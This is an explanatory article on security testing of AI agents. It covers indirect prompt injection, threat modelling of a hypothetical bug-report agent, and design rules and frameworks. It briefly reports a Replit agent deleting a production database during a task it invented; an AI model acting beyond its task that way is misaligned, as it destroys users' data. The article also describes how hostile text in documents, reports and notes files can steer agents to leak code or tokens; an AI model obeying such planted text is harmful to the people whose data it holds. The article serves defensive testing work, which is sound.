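# Security testing of AI agents: threat modelling, scoping and disclosure

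## Coding and computer-use agents, and what it means to test their security

An AI agent is a product in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps, for a user. There is no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a similar one. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent that uses websites for the user.

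Coding and computer-use agents read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails and bug reports, and they act with their user's permissions. Security testers check whether a stranger can exploit that combination, for example by writing a web page that leads the agent to send the user's private files elsewhere.

### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. According to Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

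*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and, at the end, the developer's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The next tool call may run the test suite, in which case the harness appends the error messages. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

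A tool is any function the model can call in this way, such as a file editor, a browser, a mail account, or a shell. A shell runs typed commands on the computer, so it can do nearly anything the user can.

Everything the agent reads is added to the prompt and stays there. Each new prompt in Codex normally contains the whole of the previous one, so a sentence from a file the agent opened at the third step is still part of the input at the fortieth, when the model is choosing a shell command. Codex condenses the conversation once it grows too long for the model to take in, and whatever is kept stays in later prompts. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so hostile text can remain after the task that brought it in has ended.

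### Where agents run

Coding agents on a developer's own machine work among the developer's files and can often reach saved passwords and access keys. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term "ambient authority" for access like this, which an agent inherits from its environment whether or not the task requires it. Documenting code, for example, doesn't require access to a cloud account, but if the account's keys are in the environment, any shell command can use them. The developer is at least nearby and may notice something odd.

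A build pipeline is an automated system that tests, packages and deploys code, often each time someone proposes a change. Nobody may be watching when an agent runs in one. Claude Code has a non-interactive mode for this setting, in which it takes a single prompt, works through it and exits. Goel's main worry about pipelines is that they amplify privileges. The agent may run in a tightly restricted container, but the jobs it starts can run elsewhere with production credentials and permission to deploy. An outsider's code comment could then lead the agent to start a deployment that the outsider had no right to start.

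Browser and computer-use agents use interfaces made for people. They read pages or screenshots, then click and type, often in accounts the user has already logged in to. Any page they visit could contain hostile text. Fortune (2025) reported that after Atlas launched in October 2025, several researchers showed that a few words hidden in a shared document could change what its agent did.

The same model can be much safer in one of these settings than in another. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. In a graphical computer-use setting without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Newer models do far better. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across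 129 browser scenarios. Still, a model's test result means little unless the reader knows which product the model was running in.

### Indirect prompt injection

These attacks work because a language model cannot reliably tell the text it should obey from the text it should only process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the problem with an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

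A language model has no such separation internally. It receives one long run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers try to add one. Codex, for instance, labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the item should carry. Training can teach a model to respect such labels most of the time, but because they only give text more or less weight, sufficiently persuasive low-ranking text may still override higher-ranking text.

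In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds text to a CV, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to approve the application. The model may treat this text as an instruction and put the candidate through to interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else.

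An attack on a scoring tool results in one undeserved interview, but an attack on an agent could, at worst, do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so designers should limit what a confused model can do rather than count on preventing the confusion.

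OpenAI agreed with that argument in December 2025, writing that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though attack rates have dropped a good deal since. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models with the product's automatic checks switched on. But the attacks had been optimised against an older model, and an attacker who can revise an attack against the current one has a better chance. On a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. Injection is now rare on some tests but still possible, and a product with millions of users gives attackers a great many attempts.

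### How it differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a user's attempt, in their own session, to make a model break its vendor's rules, for example by coaxing a chatbot into writing forbidden text. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection, where they may only have asked for a summary of a web page. Some writers call jailbreaking "direct" prompt injection, which makes the two attacks sound more alike than they are.

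Defences against direct prompt injection may not work against indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through chat, and more often on those that came through tools and outside content.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed that the user would type the attack. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that someone else places in content the model reads. The paper's main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block the same sort of text when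 it came from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues also tried the attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs. For the more alarming scenarios, they had to build mock applications with simulated email, an address book and a memory, because few real products had such tools yet. In one, a planted instruction copied itself into outgoing email, and in another, it entered the memory and took effect again in a later session.

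OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025 and Atlas that October, and by then agents with shells and browsers were in ordinary use. Outside researchers looked for flaws in such products. One of them, Johann Rehberger, published a series of flaws in August 2025 under the title Month of AI Bugs.

### Permission prompts, sandboxes, plugins and the Model Context Protocol

With a permission prompt, the harness shows the user a proposed action and waits for approval. The prompt works only if the user reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automatic classifier, a second model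 that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. Even so, the low refusal rate should make a security tester hesitate to treat user approval as strong protection.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. Its main advantage over a classifier is that it holds regardless of what the model decides. But it may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools the user adds from elsewhere run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

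Those added tools often come in a plugin, a package that extends an agent in one installation. A Claude Code plugin can bundle written instructions for the model, scripts that run automatically at set moments, and connections to outside services. Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI products to tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). By July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

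Each added tool creates two risks for a tester to consider. The tool could be malicious, and its output goes straight into the model's prompt, where it can carry injected instructions. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about compromised tools, but output from uncompromised tools can also carry injected instructions, as when an email tool retrieves a message written by an attacker.

### Security, capability and content

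AI developers run many kinds of test on their models, and two of them are easy to confuse with security testing.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at attacking software. That score is useful for judging how much the model could help an attacker, but it is very little help in judging whether a hostile web page could take over a product built on the model.

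Content tests measure whether a model will produce harmful material or help with a harmful request. In these tests, the user is the suspected source of harm. A model could pass every such test and still be easy to hijack, because the actions an attacker wants are often innocent in themselves. For example, forwarding an email is usually harmless, but it is a breach when the email is private and the recipient is the attacker. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 accordingly reports separate results for harmful requests, malicious use of agents and robustness to prompt injection.

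Security testing checks whether a third party can make the whole product violate the security of the person using it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates what a model is persuaded to decide from what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. An attacker who persuades the model gains nothing if the harness refuses the action. An attack can also succeed without persuading the model. Rashidi cites a flaw, since patched, in which Claude Code could run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it. This was an ordinary software bug that a tester could find without any skill at persuading models.

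The boundary of agent security is less clear when there is no attacker. Agents sometimes do damage by misreading an honest request, and the Frontier Model Forum counts this as part of agent security. The same safeguards help against both misreadings and attacks, but the two require different tests, because a test against an attacker has to start with a hostile person and a route by which their text could reach the agent.

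### How it differs from testing ordinary software

An injection may not work again when the tester repeats the same steps, whereas a conventional bug usually recurs. In March 2026 OpenAI described an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that worked 50% of the time. If the runs are independent, a tester who tried that attack three times would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing it fail every time, and might then wrongly conclude that the product was safe. Goel ran each scenario ten times for this reason. In one scenario, a small test agent built on the older model GPT-5.1 followed instructions planted in a code repository in 90% of runs, so a single trial could still have missed the problem.

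The attack is also written in plain language, which makes it harder to filter than conventional malicious input, which often has a recognisable form. An instruction can be paraphrased in countless ways, so David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. OpenAI argues that mature attacks resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people, and that spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge. Testers therefore need some sense of what a plausible bug report or business email looks like, as well as the usual technical skills.

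The product keeps changing, sometimes with little warning to testers. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had shipped a newly trained model for the agent in Atlas after its own automated attacks found a new class of injection. In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a product that by default requested approval before running commands. Five months later Anthropic began switching new sessions on several of its plans to the automatic classifier. An MCP server can change the list of tools it offers mid-conversation. Anthropic's comparison with Codex was already out of date when it was published. Anthropic notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer the week before, which "could change the results".

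## Threat modelling: what an agent can reach and who can influence it

Before attacking an agent, a tester writes a threat model, which describes what an attacker could gain from the agent and how the attacker's text could reach it. The model covers the assets (whatever needs protecting), the attackers and their powers, the entry points through which their text or code arrives, the trust boundaries, and the assumptions. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust.

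Suppose a company publishes a software library in a public repository and keeps its other code in private ones. It sets up an agent to sort incoming bug reports. Each new report starts the agent, which runs unsupervised in a container (an isolated software environment). The agent reads the report, follows any links, runs the library in a shell to try to reproduce the bug, and searches the private repositories for products that share the faulty code. Then it labels the report, posts a public reply or closes the report as a duplicate.

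The agent does all this with one access token, which lets it manage reports in the public repository and read and write the private ones. The token is stored in an environment variable, a named value that any program in the container can read. The container can also reach any address on the internet. An engineer in a hurry could easily end up with this design.

### The parts of the model

The private code and the token are the obvious assets. The bug reports are also an asset because some of them describe security flaws, and anyone hoping to exploit such a flaw would want its report removed.

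The most likely attacker is a stranger with a free account, who can file reports, comment on other people's reports, and publish web pages and link to them, but can't log in to the container or edit the harness. Other attackers can do more. An outside contributor can place text in the public code if the company accepts the change, and the author of a package that the library depends on can get code to run in the container.

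The assumptions in a threat model need as much care as the rest of it, because they determine which flaws a tester won't look for. Goel assumes that the agent is benign but fallible, that attackers influence it only through what it reads, and that the surrounding infrastructure works as designed. Those assumptions are reasonable for a study of excessive permissions, but a tester who borrowed them would have had no reason to look for the Claude Code flaw that Rashidi cites, an infrastructure bug that let an untrusted project run code too early.

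For the bug-report agent, we assume that the code host and the container work properly and that the company's employees are honest. We also make one contentious assumption, that the model may obey any instruction it reads.

### Listing the tools

The next step is an inventory of the agent's tools, with four entries for each.

| Tool | What it reads | What it can change | Whose credentials it uses | Who can write to what it reads |
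|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Reports, comments, attachments | Labels, public replies, whether a report is open | The company's token | Anyone with a free account |
| Repository tool | Public and private code | Files in the private repositories | The company's token | Employees and, for the public code, outside contributors |
| Shell | Every file and environment variable in the container | Anything in the container | Whatever the environment holds, including the token | Outside contributors, package authors, anyone whose attachment it opens |
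| Network access | Any web page | Anything a website lets a visitor change | None of its own, but a request can carry the token | Anyone with a website |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends a similar inventory, which records each capability's owner, the deployments allowed to use it and its expected effect. It also warns that approving a familiar service isn't the same as approving every action it offers. For example, searching a ticket system and administering it carry very different risks, though both may appear under one name in a settings menu.

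The last column is the easiest to leave out because it covers people who never use the agent, but it is where the attacker starts. A read-only tool can look safe if the tester doesn't ask who wrote the material it reads.

### From a stranger's text to a harmful action

A report crosses the first trust boundary when the harness copies it from the public tracker into the prompt. The second is where the harness decides whether to run the model's tool call, which is also the best place for ordinary software to block it. The third is between the container and the internet. There should be a fourth between the public and private repositories, but nothing enforces it because one token gives access to both.

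Starting from the hostile report and following the data, a tester can find at least six ways for it to end badly:

- Private code leaves over the network, because the agent opens a private repository and sends files to an outside server.
- Private code leaves in a public reply, which the attacker simply reads on the tracker.
- The token leaves, by either of those exits, after the agent reads it through the shell. The attacker can then use the token without the agent.
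- The agent alters or deletes private code.
- The agent buries genuine reports by closing or mislabelling them.
- The agent runs the attacker's program in the container, from which it can attack other machines.

Most of these paths combine tools that are harmless alone, which Goel calls composition risk. The agent's job includes reading private code and replying in public, but doing both in the same run is dangerous if a stranger's text can steer that run.

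The tester now removes one permission at a time and checks each path again.

| Permission removed | Paths that disappear | Paths that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Code theft over the network, attacks from the container | Code theft by public reply, token theft by public reply, altered code, buried reports |
| Shell | Token theft, attacks from the container | Code theft by both exits, altered code, buried reports |
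| Public replies | Code theft by public reply | All the others |
| Writing to private repositories | Altered code | All the others, though a stolen token can no longer change private code |
| All access to private repositories | Code theft by both exits, altered code | Buried reports, attacks from the container, theft of a token that is now worth much less |

Cutting off the agent's network access would not prevent data theft, because the agent could still leak private code in a public reply. To let it keep reading that code safely, the company would have to block both network access and public replies. Removing the agent's access to private code does more to reduce the risk than any other single change. The agent could then no longer check which of the company's products share the bug, but an employee could do that after the agent has sorted the report.

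No row removes the risk of buried reports, because closing reports is the agent's job and an attacker who steers the agent can always misuse that power. The company could limit the agent to suggesting closures, or make closures easy to find and undo.

One way to compare these designs is by what OpenAI calls an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can bring about before some independent decision is required. In the original design, that might be the loss of every private repository. Without private access, and with the container cut off from the internet, the maximum effect is probably that nobody sees a security report for a while. OpenAI also notes in its guide that a check late in a path doesn't undo what happened earlier. Even if a person must approve each outgoing message, the agent may already have read sensitive records, and another route may be open.

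### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tracing every path takes time, so testers also use quick rules to spot dangerous designs. The best known comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". He warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally by any route that could carry stolen data to an attacker. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out private data. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely.

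The outward leg includes any web request, even one that loads an image, and any link that the user clicks. One of Willison's examples, GitHub's official MCP server, is similar to the bug-report agent. This single tool supplied all three legs because it could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found.

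Applied to the bug-report agent, the trifecta covers the thefts of code and of the token but misses the other three paths. An attacker who wants to delete private code or bury a report doesn't need to get any data out. Willison (2025) acknowledges in a later post, *Prompt injection*, that the trifecta covers only data theft and that injection can do other, "even nastier" damage.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes part of that gap. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

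- [A] It can "process untrustworthy inputs".
- [B] It can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- [C] It can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three in one session shouldn't act alone. It needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check.

The bug-report agent has all three. The company could remove [A] by limiting the agent to reports from people the company knows, but that would defeat the purpose of a public tracker. It could remove [B] by cutting off the agent's private access, the change that did best in the table. Or it could remove [C] by having the agent draft its replies and changes for a person to approve, which depends on the approver paying attention. Meta warns about users who confirm blindly, and in Anthropic's experiment most testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

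Willison liked the rule but soon found a flaw in it. Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

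Ayzenberg's answer preserves the rule but makes it harder to apply. After losing its private access, the bug-report agent still controls the public tracker. If the tracker counts as a sensitive system, the agent still has all three properties and needs supervision. Otherwise, the agent satisfies the rule and can keep burying security reports. The tester has to decide what matters before applying the rule, so the rule can't replace a list of assets.

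Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This is safe only if the later restrictions are broad enough. A hostile report read in the first half of the session would still be in the bug-report agent's prompt when the agent opened the private repositories, so it would have to lose the ability to alter them as well as to send anything out.

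Neither test helps when there is no attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) reports that in 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a maintenance task it had invented. Meta says its rule does not address agent mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an agent's answers.

### Four frameworks on the same agent

A tester who traces paths finds only the ones they think of, so published frameworks are mainly useful for finding the rest.

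STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for software in general, lists six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Testers usually go through the list for each component and boundary. It works fairly well for the bug-report agent. Stolen code is information disclosure, altered code is tampering, and a stranger who acts through the company's token has elevated their privileges. Repudiation, which means being able to deny an action, reveals a new problem, because the code host's log would show only that the company's token made each change, not which report caused it. Denial of service reveals another, since a flood of reports could keep the agent from handling the real ones.

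STRIDE does not prompt analysts to ask whether a paragraph of English could make a trusted component act against its owner. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, criticises it for omitting attacks specific to machine learning and for handling autonomous behaviour badly. The security firm Bishop Fox makes the more practical complaint that each element in a STRIDE diagram has one type, but an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. OpenAI still recommends STRIDE for agents, and suggests in its guide treating the agent as both a service and an actor inside the organisation. That seems to be enough for an agent as simple as this one.

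Huang's alternative is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The original version divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The tester looks for threats within each layer and between layers. For the bug-report agent, the observability layer is the most useful to examine, because the agent's logs may contain private code and may be open to more people than the repositories are. One threat in the infrastructure layer is that someone has tampered with the container image. Many other entries, such as false ratings in agent marketplaces and manipulation of agent pricing, don't apply to this agent, and the tester has to filter them out.

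Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, built the framework into a code scanner called TITO and ran it on an assistant with a shell, file access, web browsing, database queries and outgoing notifications. It mapped 169 data flows and reported nine threats. The most valuable result was a complete path from user input through the model to the tools, with no permission check along it. Leath and Huang are promoting their own tool, though, and they also report that every agent with tool access has critical findings, so the presence of such findings can't help a company choose between two designs. The scanner also reads source code, so it could miss the reach of the bug-report agent's token, which is probably a setting at the code host.

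Testers who use MAESTRO should write out each layer's name, because the layer numbers are not used consistently. Layer 4 is deployment infrastructure in Huang's original, but Leath and Huang also use the number for tools acting on outside systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the industry group released for open peer review in June, has ten layers.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. It lists ten risks: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. It describes all ten as lived experience and names an incident for six of them.

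A single attack on the bug-report agent can fall under several entries. A hostile report hijacks the agent's goal, the agent misuses its shell, the shell runs the attacker's code, and the token supplies privileges that the task never needed. A tester who counts entries will report four flaws when there is only one attack path. The entry on exploitation of human trust does add a risk that the earlier tracing missed. The agent could write a convincing summary that leads an employee to do the damage, and removing the agent's permissions wouldn't prevent that.

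Checklists can also lead testers to rule out threats too early. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, used the OWASP list to plan 23 tests of coding agents on a developer's machine, including Claude Code, and kept the first five entries. Gore excluded memory poisoning, arguing that it requires long-term storage such as a vector database, which a coding agent on one machine doesn't have. But Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, include Claude Code among the agents that keep persistent memory, instructions and settings on the user's machine. Ordinary files are enough for memory poisoning, so Chen and colleagues have the stronger case, and a developer relying on Gore's scope would leave a real entry point untested.

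MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, catalogues attackers' techniques by the tactical goals they serve. A tester can use it to describe an attack on the bug-report agent step by step in terms that other security teams recognise. The October 2025 version had 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and new ones included poisoning an agent's context and modifying its configuration. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques.

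That version also began to grade the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The release post for OWASP's list gives no such grades, and they make ATLAS worth consulting when there isn't time to test every path. MITRE (2026) also used the catalogue to map attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to look for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. For the bug-report agent, access to the private repositories is a chokepoint in three of the six paths.

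ATLAS covers attacks by adversaries, so it leaves out mistakes an agent makes on its own. It also doesn't show what a particular agent's token gives access to, and it doesn't cover everything an attacker does once the agent has a shell. Chen and colleagues took their categories for poisoned memory from ATLAS but used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, for acts such as deleting files and changing permissions.

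### Entry points that take effect later

Hostile text can also do harm in a later run than the one in which it arrives. Suppose the company now lets the agent keep a notes file so that it can recognise bugs it has seen before. A hostile report in January could lead the agent to write a false note, and the agent could act on that note in March while handling an honest report. The last column of the inventory should read "anyone with a free account" for the notes file, because although only the agent writes to it, the agent writes down what strangers tell it.

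The Rule of Two needs care here because it counts properties within a session. The note might be the only outside text in the March session. If the tester classes the note as the agent's own data, the session seems to lack [A] and passes the rule.

Chen and colleagues use the term "self-state attack" for an attack that corrupts the files that govern an agent's later behaviour. An ordinary sandbox can block access to a forbidden server, but it can't block changes to the agent's notes file without also stopping the agent from taking notes. The operating system may be unable to distinguish a hostile edit from a legitimate one, because both can involve the same program making the same kind of change to the same file. An edit of four bytes or fewer may be enough if it flips a setting. In their experiments, file-level controls either left another route open to the attacker or blocked legitimate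 updates too, and detectors flagged a good deal of normal activity. Restoring from protected backups reversed every corruption they tested, but someone still has to know which backup predates the attack.

Plugins can change after approval. A connector that can only read data today may gain write access in its next update, and OpenAI advises companies to block such new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. The inventory should therefore name whoever can publish an update. Some plugins are also unsafe from the start. Gore cites January 2026 research that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills (packages of instructions that extend an agent) and strong signs of malicious intent in 5.2%.

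Messages between agents can carry a stranger's text far beyond the agent that first received it. Suppose the bug-report agent passes a summary to a second agent, which writes fixes and can merge them into the product. The second agent never sees the public tracker, and its designers may think of its input as internal. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent that the others accept as a peer, and recommends signed messages and mutual authentication. Those measures stop impostors, but they don't help if a hostile report has influenced the genuine bug-report agent's summary, because a signature verifies only who sent the message. It is safer to trust the summary no more than the least trusted text used to produce it.

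### If the model can always be fooled

There is good evidence that someone can always find words that fool the model. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, revising their attacks as they went. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero for attackers. If every model can be fooled, a stranger could turn any agent against its owner, and threat modelling might seem pointless because no diagram will change that.

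The usual reply is to accept the premise. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker controls the agent's decisions, and study only what the agent can then do with its own permissions. David C's advice to limit what a confused model can do rests on the same assumption. The company can easily apply this method to the bug-report agent by imagining the attacker in the model's place, with its tools, and listing what that person could do. In the original design, the attacker could steal or damage the private code. Without private access, they could do neither. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this difference, because the model is equally easy to fool in both designs.

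Assuming that the model has been hijacked also deals with a difficulty that Leath and Huang raise. Trust boundaries in conventional software are fairly fixed, but the ones an agent crosses depend on its model's output at run time, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Under this assumption, the tester doesn't need to predict the sequence, only to know what the tools permit. The shell can run almost anything, so for that tool the tester has to list what the container permits instead.

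It makes sense to assume a hijack when listing the attack paths, but to use the measured odds of one when deciding which paths to fix first. Current models resist most of the attacks in published tests, and a company that removed every power a hijacked agent could misuse, such as sending email, would have almost no useful agents left.

Permissions cannot stop every attack either. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that encounters hostile text while fixing a bug. Repository rules stop the agent from merging its own change, so the worst remaining outcomes are wasted time and a bad proposal. This works because proposing and merging require separate permissions. But the permission that lets an agent close a duplicate report also lets it close a real security report, and permission to write notes allows false notes as well as true ones. The main defence is then the model's own resistance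 to manipulation, backed only by review and the chance to undo the damage, so testers will learn most from trying to fool the model in these cases. Where the company claims that a boundary would stop the attack, the tester should instead follow the path to the affected system and check that it does.

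## What counts as a vulnerability in an agent

A tester who has traced a stolen file back to a hostile bug report still has to convince the vendor that the product has a flaw. Vendors reject some such findings as intended behaviour, or as a limitation that all language models share. Their decision affects whether anyone fixes the problem and whether the tester earns a reward. It can also affect whether the flaw gets a CVE, a public identifier that security teams use to track a single vulnerability.

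### A working definition

The organisations that issue these identifiers follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under those rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality (the wrong person can read data), integrity (the wrong person can change it) or availability (the system stops working for the people who need it). A broader wording in the rules covers any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

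A vulnerability in an agent is a weakness in the product that lets someone violate a security property the product ought to protect. Several things people report as vulnerabilities don't fit this definition.

A model's general susceptibility to planted instructions doesn't fit the definition of a vulnerability. Removing the bug-report agent's access to private code protected the code without making the model any harder to fool, so the vulnerability was in the combination of model, tools and permissions. Under the CVE rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which supports this reading.

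Intended behaviour is harder to separate from vulnerabilities, because a vendor can intend something dangerous. The bug-report agent is supposed to post public replies, so a public reply is not a flaw in itself. But if the agent also has a token for every private repository, saying that this was intended is a poor defence. The CVE rules address a similar problem with default settings. Under those rules, a default that surprises users or that an attacker can exploit directly should count as a vulnerability, though the organisation assigning the identifier may excuse one that is consistently well documented and widely known.

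A harmful output, such as a racist joke or advice on committing a crime, breaks a content rule rather than a security policy. It can do damage without compromising anyone's data, account or machine. An agent that deletes the wrong folder through its own mistake damages the user's data, but nobody has exploited anything.

### The outcome view and the mechanism view

People who accept this definition can still disagree about prompt injection. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe two positions, which we can call the outcome view and the mechanism view. The argument for the outcome view goes roughly like this:

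1. A vendor's security process exists to protect certain properties, such as the secrecy of a customer's files.
2. An attacker who extracts those files violates that property, whatever technique they use.
3. The technique affects how the vendor should repair the product, but not whether the product failed to protect the customer.
4. So a leak caused by prompt injection is a vulnerability, just as a leak caused by SQL injection is.

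Microsoft's practice fits this argument fairly well. Microsoft (2025) describes indirect prompt injection as a technique that can have various security impacts, of which data theft is among the most widely demonstrated. In 2026 it treated one method of such theft as an ordinary vulnerability. The security firm Varonis had found SearchLeak, a chain of three weaknesses, including a form of prompt injection, that could let an attacker steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain*, none of the weaknesses was very worrying alone, but Microsoft gave the chain a CVE, classed it as critical and issued a patch.

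The best objection to counting a fooled agent as a vulnerability is that the same outcome can occur when no product is defective. If a con artist emails an employee and tricks them into sending back a confidential file, nobody assigns a CVE to the email program. OpenAI compares mature prompt injections to social engineering, so by this argument a fooled agent shouldn't count either.

An email program that sends out a confidential file is carrying out an order from a person entitled to give it. When an agent is fooled into sending the file, its vendor built the thing that was fooled, and chose to let it read confidential files and send messages in the same run. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it depends on what the product was supposed to prevent as well as on the outcome, and for many agents nobody has written that down.

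Supporters of the mechanism view start from how a bug process works:

1. The process is useful when a report identifies a particular flaw that engineers can fix and then check.
2. A model's tendency to follow persuasive text has no such fix, because blocking one phrasing leaves countless others.
3. Reports that can't lead to a fix take up time that fixable flaws need.
4. So this tendency is a property of the technology. Vendors should reduce it through research and training, and keep it out of the bug process.

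Google's experience with jailbreaks illustrates the first two premises. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that duplicate reports are hard to identify, which is a serious problem for a programme that pays only the first reporter. When staff can't reproduce an attack, they also may not know whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI made the argument about fixes explicitly, calling model security issues "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

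The premise about time has become more pressing. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google temporarily stopped accepting product reports through its open-source reward programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. This shows how easily submissions can overwhelm a bug-reporting process, although these weren't reports of jailbreaks.

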